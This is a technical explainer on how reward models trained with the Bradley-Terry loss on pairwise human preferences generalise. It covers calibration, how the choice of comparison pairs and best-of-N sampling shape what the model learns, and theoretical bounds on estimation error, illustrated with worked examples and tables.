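# How reward models trained on pairwise human preferences generalise, and how to estimate their error

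## Reward models, the Bradley-Terry loss and what it means to generalise

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a human labeller picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as helpfulness or tone. Labellers cannot rate every response that a language model produces during training, so the reward model scores them instead. This works well only if its scores also rank responses correctly in comparisons that no labeller made.

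Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first teach a pretrained language model to answer questions by imitating good answers. They then collect human preferences and train the reward model on them, usually starting from a copy of the instruction-tuned model. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to favour responses that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method standard in 2022, with a reward model trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

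### How developers use reward models in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that must pass tests, developers increasingly use the result of that check as the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with program-checked rewards alone, on the grounds that every prompt in its training data could be checked this way and that noise from a learned reward model could overwhelm the training signal.

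Developers still use learned reward models for tasks where no program can check the output. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training an open language model, trains against scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly available reward model, with an added penalty for length. Developers also use reward models to select training data. For the chat examples described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest.

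That last reward model is generative, meaning it is a language model that gives its verdict as text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has also moved to this approach. The company no longer uses conventional scalar reward models, and instead has the language model under training grade responses against written rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations.

Whether generative models generalise better is less settled than this trend suggests. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) claims that they do, citing earlier work. The experiments in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggest that size decides which type does better. Scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved a good deal between 7 and 32 billion, while scalar models improved little even at 70 billion. NVIDIA trained the generative model for Nemotron 3 Nano largely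 on human preference pairs, so which pairs labellers saw and how far they agreed still matter.

### From a preference to a loss

The statisticians Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. In it every item has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

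A network can output any real number, positive or negative, so the usual move is to write each strength as p = eʳ and let the network output r. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's term, which leaves

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the reward difference, the score of one response minus the score of the other. To fit the network, developers choose the parameters that make the observed preferences as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the average over all pairs of

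loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where a pair is one prompt, two responses and one label. This is the Bradley-Terry loss. Some papers write it as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is the same quantity.

For example, suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model scores two answers 1.8 and 0.6. The reward difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.769, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first answer is 77%. The loss is −log 0.769 = 0.263 if the labeller prefers the first answer and −log 0.231 = 1.463 if they prefer the second (natural logarithms throughout). A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of log 2 = 0.693 either way.

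The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference determines how strongly a pair affects the network during training. Its size is 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.23 when the labeller agrees with the model in this example and 0.77 when the labeller disagrees. At a difference of 6 in the right direction, it falls to 0.0025. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no effect on training, while pairs it ranks wrongly continue to affect it, including those whose labels are mistaken. The loss never reaches zero, since a larger difference in the right direction always lowers it a little further. A network that can rank all its training pairs correctly can therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores.

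Developers turn a language model into a reward model by adding one linear layer, which converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a number. The network scores each response in a pair separately, and only the loss combines the two scores, so the trained model can also score a single response.

### Why the zero point means nothing

Suppose someone adds 100 to the score of every response to the carpet question. The two answers now have scores of 101.8 and 100.6, the difference is still 1.2, and the predicted probability and the loss stay where they were. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general statement. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt x alone, and replace r(x, y) by r(x, y) + c(x). Then

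[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and every preference probability is unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and no number of comparisons within prompts will reveal it.

So a raw score has no meaning by itself. If a carpet answer scores 1.8 and a poem written for another prompt scores 0.9, the carpet answer isn't necessarily better, because the gap may come entirely from the two arbitrary constants. It is safe to use raw scores to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, but not to average them over different sets of prompts, and a high average is not evidence that the reward model is accurate. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to downstream.

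### What the model assumes about labellers

The Bradley-Terry formula came from contests between players, so applying it to human labels needs justification. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states a set of assumptions under which human labels follow the formula.

They assume that each response y to a prompt x has a fixed utility r(x, y), the same for everyone. A labeller A does not perceive this utility exactly but adds a personal bias b(x, y, A), then picks the response with the higher total. The labeller's choice involves no chance at all. Chance enters because the labeller is a random draw from a population, and the assumption about that population is specific: the difference between a labeller's biases towards the two responses follows the standard logistic distribution, independently for each comparison. The labeller prefers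 y₁ when

r(x, y₁) + b(x, y₁, A) > r(x, y₂) + b(x, y₂, A)

which is to say when the bias towards y₂ exceeds the bias towards y₁ by less than the utility difference. For a logistic variable the probability of that is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), the Bradley-Terry formula.

The differences in bias can all be logistic even when there are more than two responses. This holds if each response's bias is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with a common scale. With three responses, the difference between the first and third is the sum of the difference between the first and second and the difference between the second and third. The sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are not independent, because both include the second response's bias.

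If the differences are normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's model of 1927, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. After rescaling, the two curves nearly coincide for responses with similar rewards but differ in the tails. At a reward difference of 6, the Bradley-Terry model gives the weaker response about a 1 in 400 chance of winning, while a normal curve matched to it near the middle gives about 1 in 4,700. A careless click on an easy pair is therefore much less improbable under the Bradley-Terry model, though still very unlikely.

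The assumption that each response has a fixed utility matters more than the choice of curve. It implies that if 70% of labellers prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then 84% must prefer A to C, because reward differences add. Real preferences may not follow this pattern, and several earlier critics of the Bradley-Terry model have attacked it on this ground. The assumption also treats all disagreement as noise around one shared value. A reward difference of 1.2 may describe a response that everyone considers slightly better, though hurried labellers sometimes miss this, or a population in which 77% like bulleted lists and 23% firmly dislike them. One label per pair cannot distinguish these cases, and more careful labelling would help only in the first. The assumption that labels are independent is also doubtful, since a labeller who likes long answers brings that preference to every pair.

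### Ranking 130 chatbots is an easier problem

The Bradley-Terry model has worked well on a related task, ranking chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a website on which users compare anonymous answers from two chatbots, uses it for this purpose. Sun and colleagues cite figures of 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. The ranking requires estimating only 130 scores. In theory, estimating N scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. For 130 chatbots that is roughly 630, ignoring the constant factor, and Chatbot Arena has thousands of times as many.

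In reward modelling, the "players" are individual responses, and each is typically compared only once. N responses then yield N/2 comparisons, which is fewer than the N unknown scores.

An invented dataset will illustrate the contrast and serve for other calculations. It has 2,000 prompts, each with four responses from the same language model. Each of twenty labellers takes 100 prompts and ranks the four responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six pairs, so the dataset has 12,000 pairs, 600 from each labeller. The design resembles that of InstructGPT, whose labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. The dataset is small by present standards; the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 pairs.

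The invented dataset has 8,000 responses, for which N log N is about 72,000, six times the number of pairs available. The shortfall is worse than this ratio suggests, because responses are only compared within the same prompt. The pairs therefore form 2,000 unconnected groups, and each response has only three comparisons, all from one person's ranking. Even perfect separate estimates for the 8,000 responses would be useless, because the reward model has to score new responses.

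The way out is old. Sports analysts who must rate a new team before its first match use facts about the team, and in 1973 Springall proposed the corresponding version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which an item's score is a weighted sum of its features. Fitting it amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features. Imagine a toy reward model with two features:

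score = 0.4 × (length in hundreds of words) − 1.5 × (number of factual errors)

A 300-word response with one error scores −0.3 and a 100-word response without errors scores 0.4, so the model predicts a 67% chance that the shorter one is preferred. It can make this prediction even if neither response appeared in an earlier comparison. A real reward model works the same way, except that its network learns thousands of features from the text, and nobody chooses or names them.

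Features allow a reward model trained on 12,000 pairs to score new text, but they also allow errors to spread. If every long response in the training pairs were free of errors, the data could not determine how much of the preference to credit to length and how much to accuracy. Several sets of weights would fit the pairs equally well but give different scores to a long, wrong answer. The Arena's ranking avoids this problem because it only scores chatbots that have already played matches.

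### Four kinds of new comparison

Generalisation error is the expected error on a new pair from a stated population. The population has to specify where the prompts come from, which models write the responses and which people do the labelling. In symbols,

generalisation error = E[ℓ(r; x, y₁, y₂, label)]

where ℓ is the chosen measure of error and the expectation runs over random prompts, responses and labellers from that population. The generalisation gap is this quantity minus the average error on the training pairs. Without a population neither has a value, and "the reward model is 75% accurate" leaves out half the claim.

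New comparisons can differ from the training pairs in four ways, which call for different tests.

| What is new | What stays the same | How one could test it with the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for known prompts | Prompts, labellers, source of responses | Sample a fifth response to a training prompt and ask the original labeller to place it in the ranking |
| Prompts | Labellers, source of responses | Keep 200 prompts, with all 1,200 of their pairs, out of training |
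| Labellers | Prompts, source of responses | Ask a twenty-first person to rank the responses to some training prompts |
| Source of responses | Prompts, labellers | Have a different language model answer the prompts and ask the same labellers to rank its answers |

The existing data only allow the test on new prompts. Withholding random pairs is not a sound test for known prompts, because three of the six pairs in every ranking of four responses follow from the other three. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so a network that has learned the first two pairs may get the third right for that reason alone. Withholding everything from one labeller does not isolate the effect of a new person. Each prompt has only one labeller, so the test set would also contain 100 new prompts, and either change could cause a drop in accuracy.

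A change in the source of responses is the hardest to avoid, because normal use of the reward model causes it. Zhao defines a separate generalisation gap for this change, which is the difference in the quality of preference predictions between responses like those in the training data and responses from the language model after optimisation. These two sets of responses can differ widely, as in the Rufus-Air recipe, where a reward model built by one team scores the responses that another team's language model produces during training. If the reward model's makers measured its error rate on their own held-out pairs, the result would describe a different population of responses, and the language model moves further from that population with every update that the reward model drives.

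### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. It is easy to explain but ignores confidence, so a reward difference of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as one of 5.

Log loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the pairs of interest. Confident correct predictions lower it, and confident mistakes raise it. The baseline to beat is 0.693, the loss from giving each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

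A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often labellers prefer each response. For example, among the pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, labellers should prefer that response 80% of the time. To check this, one sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often labellers chose the response in question.

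Suppose three reward models face the 1,200 held-out pairs from the invented dataset, and each ranks 900 of them correctly.

| Model | Probability it gives to the response it favours | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% on every pair | 75% | 0.562 |
| B | 99.6% on every pair | 75% | 1.377 |
| C | 95% on half the pairs (correct on 95% of them), 55% on the rest (correct on 55%) | 75% | 0.443 |

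Model B is model A with every score multiplied by five. This doesn't change the order of the responses, so accuracy stays the same, but the log loss more than doubles, to about twice what a model would get by giving every pair 50%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 300 wrong pairs, which add 5.5 each. The increase is entirely due to poor calibration, and dividing the scores by five reverses it. Models A and C are both calibrated, but C has the lower loss because its predictions are more confident on easy pairs than on hard ones. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If the responses appear in random order, a model that gives every pair 50% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which response is better.

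The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true utility ranks the same response first. On that view, accuracy is close to the right measure, and B is as good as A. The argument holds for picking the best of several candidates, but it is weaker for reinforcement learning, where developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In Zhao's solution of that problem, the optimal policy depends on the score divided by the strength of the penalty, so multiplying all the scores by five has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a fifth. A developer can correct for uniform overconfidence by retuning the penalty. But if the overconfidence is worse for some kinds of prompt than for others, no single penalty will correct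 it for all of them, and pairwise accuracy will not reveal the problem.

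## Choosing which responses to compare

A developer chooses which two responses each labeller compares. This choice limits what the reward model can learn, and some of those limits remain no matter how many labels the developer collects.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

Suppose a developer could collect as many labels as they liked for every pair in a dataset. For each pair they would learn how often labellers prefer one response to the other, and nothing else. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this set of win rates the conditional preference distribution. If P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a random entry in the dataset has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′, then

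win rate of y over y′ = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss does not always recover these win rates. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it gives the closest win rates a Bradley-Terry model can produce. They measure closeness by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If no Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, the result therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected.

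Suppose labellers compare three responses to one prompt, and prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. This can happen when different labellers care about different things. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry model gives the three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the developer never asks these same labellers to compare A with C, a model can fit the other two pairs perfectly, with a reward difference of 0.405 for each. It then predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

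### When a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly

A Bradley-Terry model fits the win rates exactly if there is a positive function h for which

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

on every pair in the data. Nobody can check this directly when most pairs appear only once, so Pukdee and colleagues give a condition on how the data came about. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, meaning that seeing one does not help to guess the other, a Bradley-Terry model fits and its score is

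r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ is the probability of y among chosen responses and p₋ its probability among rejected ones.

A developer could meet this condition deliberately by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. Suppose the strong model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 30%, while the weak model gives A 20% and B 30%. The scores are log 3 = 1.10 for A and 0 for B, so the predicted probability that A wins is 75%. This matches the dataset, where A beats B in 18% of entries and loses to it in 6%. But the score only measures how much more often the strong model writes a response than the weak model does, so if the strong model opens with a compliment more often, the reward model will score compliments more highly.

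Independence is sufficient but not necessary for a Bradley-Terry model to fit. The converse result is weaker, showing only that any win rates of the Bradley-Terry form could have come from some dataset with independent responses. The two responses in a pair in the invented dataset are not independent, since a mediocre winner suggests a poor loser, but a Bradley-Terry model can still fit if the labellers' choices follow the formula. Pukdee and colleagues give a case that should worry developers more, in which someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

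### Margin and connectivity

With a limited number of labels, how well the reward model ranks new pairs depends on each pair's margin, which is the size of the true reward difference, and on the model's error in estimating that difference. The model ranks a pair correctly whenever the error is smaller than the margin. For example, an error of 0.9 cannot reverse the order of a pair with a margin of 1.2, but it can if the margin is 0.5.

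Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons pin down reward differences on the test pairs. Take any two candidate reward functions, f and g, and write Δf and Δg for their reward differences on a pair. In the general form that the team adopted in later work, connectivity is

λ = minimum over f and g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²]

If λ is zero, two reward functions can agree on every training pair and still disagree on test pairs, and more labels of the same kind will never distinguish between them.

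Return to the question about red wine on a carpet. Suppose A and B are short answers, C and D are long ones, and the developer only compares short with short and long with long. Labellers prefer A to B 80% of the time and C to D 80% of the time, so both reward differences are log 4 = 1.39. These two sets of scores fit the data equally well:

| | A (short) | B (short) | C (long) | D (long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
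| First set | 1.39 | 0 | 4.39 | 3 |
| Second set | 1.39 | 0 | −1.61 | −3 |

The first set ranks both long answers above both short ones, and the second does the reverse. Four of the six possible pairs contain one short and one long answer, and the data don't show which answer people prefer in those pairs.

A few comparisons between the groups help only a little. Suppose the developer has 1,000 labels for A and B, 1,000 for C and D, and 20 for B and C, of which C wins 12. The best estimate of C's lead over B is log(12/8) = 0.41, with a standard error of 0.46, so B may well be the better answer. The standard error for A's lead over B is only 0.08. Every comparison between a short and a long answer depends on the 20 labels for B and C.

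| How the developer spreads 2,020 labels | Connectivity, tested on all six pairs equally |
|---|---|
| Half on A–B, half on C–D | 0 |
| 1,000 on A–B, 1,000 on C–D, 20 on B–C | 0.015 |
| Equally on A–B, B–C and C–D | 0.29 |
| Equally on all six pairs | 1 |

When each response has its own free score, as here, connectivity is proportional to the Fiedler value, a graph theory measure of how close a network is to splitting into separate pieces.

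Features can link responses that nobody compared, but the training pairs still can't separate the effects of length and accuracy if the two always go together. Suppose each extra hundred words comes with one fewer error. The toy model, with its weights of 0.4 on length and −1.5 on errors, then gives a reward difference of 1.9 per hundred words. So does a model with a weight of 1.9 on length and none on errors. But if one new answer is 200 words longer than another and has one more error, the first model gives the longer answer a 33% chance of being preferred and the second gives it 98%.

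Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in a lower bound on accuracy, measured against the true order. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C / (k²λ)

where D is a constant and C depends on the flexibility of the network and shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

Wide margins have a drawback that the bound on accuracy doesn't account for. At a reward difference of 6, the weaker response wins about once in 400 comparisons, so it would take thousands of labels to tell a difference of 6 from one of 7. Sun and colleagues conclude from their convergence theory that developers should compare responses fairly close in reward if they want to estimate the size of reward differences. Developers who only need the right order can use wider margins.

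In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that low connectivity reliably accompanied poor accuracy but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, as expected of a worst-case measure. They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. An existing reward model supplied the test labels.

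| Training data | Average margin of the learned scores | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Margins alone cannot explain why SHP did better than the two safety-related datasets, and connectivity is a plausible reason. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and did no worse. We can't tell whether connectivity is the reason from only four datasets that also differ in subject and labelling. Unsurprisingly, UltraFeedback did best on its own test set.

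### Best-of-N pairs

Many developers sample N responses to a prompt, label the best one as chosen, and label either the worst or a random one of the others as rejected. With N = 2, this is the ordinary comparison of two samples. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward such data induce.

Let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the language model is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N responses is y if all N are no better than y but not all are strictly worse, so with no ties

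P_best(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

If the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same model, the independence condition holds and the induced reward is

r(y) = log [P_best(y) / P_base(y)] + constant

where P_base is the model's ordinary probability of writing y. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the denominator becomes P_worst(y) = (1 − F⁻(y))ᴺ − (1 − F(y))ᴺ. Both rewards put responses in their true order.

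The sizes of the reward differences, however, depend on N. When each individual response is rare, the first formula simplifies to (N − 1) log q plus a constant, where q is the share of the model's responses that y beats. The reward difference between a response at the 60th percentile and one at the 40th is then (N − 1) × log 1.5. That is 0.41 for N = 2 and 6.1 for N = 16, even though people's opinions of the two responses are the same in both cases. A reward difference learned from such data therefore does not measure how strongly people prefer one response, and a developer who changes N may have to retune the penalty in reinforcement learning.

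In practice, the rejected response comes from the same batch as the chosen one and is always worse, so no Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. With perfect labels, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow. If the scores are bounded, the learned reward differences approach those in the formulas as N increases.

A larger N widens every margin, but it also leaves the dataset with fewer comparisons between two middling responses, because the best of, say, 16 responses is rarely middling. In the table, "middling" means between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

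| N | Reward difference, 60th v. 40th percentile | Both responses middling, best v. random | Both responses middling, best v. worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 18% | 6% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 6.1 | 0.6% | 0.002% |

As N grows, comparing the best response with a random one produces a graph that approaches a star, where every other response is linked only to the best. If the best is compared with the worst instead, the graph shrinks towards a single link. Pukdee and colleagues' lower bound on connectivity falls exponentially with N, but their upper bound does not fall to zero, so connectivity may actually fall less than the lower bound allows.

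They recommend using a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are plentiful, with the savings on generation used for more pairs. In their simulation with 16 items, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs upwards N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a larger N also helped when there were few pairs, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. But the smaller N never overtook the larger one. They suggest that connectivity matters less when the test pairs do not cover all responses evenly.

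The advice for scarce labels depends on how much work each label takes. Finding the best of N responses in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes at most log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds. If people found each winner by knockout, the 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and twice as many generated responses, for the same accuracy. A large N saves labour only if people can spot the best response at a glance, as they might with images. The UltraFeedback experiment did not measure this effort, because an existing reward model did all the labelling.

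Developers can also change which responses the language model supplies. The margin between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues call this share the between mass. They tested the idea with N = 4 and 512 pairs per dataset, making responses from a chosen band of quality more or less common. For safety prompts, adding low-scoring responses helped most, and adding high-scoring ones clearly hurt. This fits the theory, because the comparisons that matter for safety are between harmful and acceptable answers, and mediocre answers fall between the two.

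The result for school mathematics is harder to interpret. The team had recommended including many nearly correct solutions, yet accuracy rose when they removed medium-scoring responses. They point out that the model's typical response already scored about as well as the correct answers in the test set, so its medium-scoring responses were above the range of the comparisons of interest. This explanation is reasonable, but a developer relying only on the principle might have predicted that removing those responses would lower accuracy.

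### Comparing answers to different prompts

The designs so far compare responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that nothing in the mathematics requires this, and that comparing answers to different prompts would produce better labels. They model a labeller who picks the better response with probability σ(β × reward difference), where β stands for skill. If β is 1 and the reward differences follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the labels are right 67.5% of the time. With a variance of 2 they are right 72.5% of the time. (The paper attaches these percentages to the variance of a single response's reward, but its own formula gives 72.5% and 77.8% on that reading.)

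Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward than responses to the same prompt, because some prompts get better answers than others. If the average reward varies between prompts as much as rewards vary within a prompt, comparing across prompts doubles the variance of the difference in reward and raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%, with no change in the labeller.

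Sun and colleagues tested the idea as part of an experiment with more than 12,000 runs. It varied seven things:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Language model writing the responses | Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning |
| Prompts | Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets |
| Choice of pair | Two random responses; the two middle-ranked of ten; the highest and lowest of ten |
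| Labeller skill (β) | 0.5, 0.7, 1, 3, 5, 10 |
| Reward model | Bradley-Terry network; two classifiers that predict whether a single response won its comparison |
| Number of labels | 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 |
| Random seed | Five |

The six skill levels correspond to error rates from 38% down to 5%. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. An existing "golden" reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, then scored the picks.

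With 40,000 labels and β = 1, comparisons across prompts gave better results than comparisons within prompts. The advantage was largest for the two middle-ranked responses of ten, where within-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. It was smaller for the highest- and lowest-ranked of ten, though comparing across prompts did no evident harm there. Random pairs had reward differences about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary data collection may have the same problem.

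The experiment used a golden reward model instead of human labellers, which matters more here than in most simulations. The model can compare an answer about carpet with a poem by subtracting one reward from the other. But if it was trained on comparisons within prompts, as reward models normally are, the difference includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A person might find the same comparison hard or even meaningless. The theory assumes that labellers judge a given reward difference equally well whether or not the prompts match, and the experiment builds that assumption into its labels.

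### Responses that share a beginning

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares responses to the same prompt but changes how the language model writes them. Usually the model writes each response separately, which they call a chain. In their alternative, the model returns to a point partway through a response and continues differently, repeating this until the responses form a tree. Two responses can then share their first paragraph and differ only afterwards.

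Their theory treats responses as points in a network. A labelled pair links two points, and further links join responses whose rewards are likely to be similar given what the language model learned in pretraining. The uncertainty about which of two responses is better depends on the noise along the path between them. The theory favours trees when the task is very diverse and labels are few enough for that noise to stay large. In that case trees reduce the uncertainty by a factor of

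(log n)^(1−α) / log log n

where n is the number of pairs and α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly responses become alike as one divides them into smaller groups. If the noise becomes negligible, chains do better, and on less diverse tasks the two come out level. The formula leaves out constant factors. For 20,000 pairs it gives 2.7 if α is 0.2 and 0.7 if α is 0.8, so it makes no firm prediction for a dataset of realistic size.

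The tests are more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 to label tree and chain datasets of about 20,000 pairs each for dialogue, mathematics and summarisation. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. The language models trained with tree data beat those trained with chain data in 74% of comparisons in dialogue, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summarisation. In a separate dialogue test, they fine-tuned the language model on the response that the reward model ranked highest out of N. Results kept improving up to N = 512 with the tree reward model but hardly changed with the chain one.

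GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the main comparisons, so part of the advantage could reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences. The win rates also measure the trained language models rather than the reward models, whose accuracy on new pairs would be more direct evidence of generalisation. Regardless of these caveats, trees let labellers skip the text that two responses share, which cut the amount to read by about a quarter in dialogue and mathematics but by less than 1% in summarisation.

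## How many comparisons are enough in theory

Even well-chosen pairs yield only estimates of the true rewards, because each label is partly random. Statisticians have proved upper bounds on the resulting error, most of which shrink as the number of pairs grows. The simplest bounds assume that labels are independent. Labels from one person's ranking aren't, but treating the 12,000 pairs in the invented dataset as independent makes the bounds easier to follow.

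### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward model that computes a weighted sum of d features:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

where φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights. In a language model, the features could be the numbers in the network's internal state at the last token, if the developer freezes the network and trains only the final linear layer. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward has the same form, with weights θ*. If θ̂ stands for the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

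‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the number of features, C is an unspecified constant and γ depends on how large reward differences can be. The error is of order √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many pairs, and keeping it the same with twice as many features takes twice as many pairs.

The bars on the left do not denote ordinary distance. They weight each direction by how much the training pairs vary in it:

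‖θ̂ − θ*‖² = average over training pairs of (estimated reward difference − true reward difference)²

The bound therefore limits the typical error in reward differences on the training pairs, but the error on new pairs can be much larger. In the earlier example where each extra hundred words came with one fewer factual error, two sets of weights agreed on the reward difference for every training pair, so the distance between them in this norm is zero. But on a new pair in which one answer is 200 words longer and has one more error, the reward differences they give are 4.5 apart.

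Partial coverage can also hide a large error in the weight on a single feature. Suppose that exactly one response cites a source in only 1% of pairs. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the training pairs is then compatible with an error of 1.0 in the weight on citations, because 0.01 × 1.0² = 0.1².

The bound can't be turned into a number of pairs because the constant C is unknown. But Zhu and colleagues also give the distribution of the estimated weights for large n, which implies that the extra log loss on new pairs from the same population averages about d/(2n). For the toy model with two features and 12,000 pairs, this is 0.00008. With the same number of pairs, the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B's internal state would give 0.17, which is large given that a model that gives every pair 50% has a log loss of only 0.693. The 0.17 is a rough figure because the approximation is poor with only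 three pairs per feature. Keeping the extra loss below 0.01 requires 50 pairs per feature, or about 205,000 pairs for 4,096 features. A penalty on large weights would reduce the number of pairs needed.

### Why large reward differences make the constant worse

If M is the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow, then

γ = 1 / (2 + e^M + e^−M)

This is the slope of the logistic function at M. Near a reward difference of 0, increasing the difference by 0.1 raises the better response's chance of being preferred by 2.5 percentage points. At a difference of 6, the same increase raises it by only 0.02 percentage points, so the labels hardly change.

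| Reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | Slope | Labels on one pair of responses for a standard error of 0.1 | Pairs needed for the same bound if this is the limit M, relative to a limit near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 | 31 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 41,000 | 10,000 |

The last column grows faster than the one before it because the bound contains γ squared and applies the slope at M to every pair. The bound overstates the number of comparisons needed for a dataset in which most differences are small.

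### From good estimates to good choices

Developers use reward models to choose between responses, so much of the theory measures regret. Regret is the average true reward lost by taking the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. Small errors on the training pairs do not guarantee low regret. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the expected regret stays above 0.1 no matter how many pairs the developer collects.

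*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that helps to explain how this can happen. Labellers compare A with B and B with C thousands of times each, but C with D only once. Suppose C is the best response and D's true reward is lower by 1. D has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, minimising the loss pushes D's score as far above C's as the limits on the weights allow, and the model picks D. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.27, and more comparisons among A, B and C will not reduce it.

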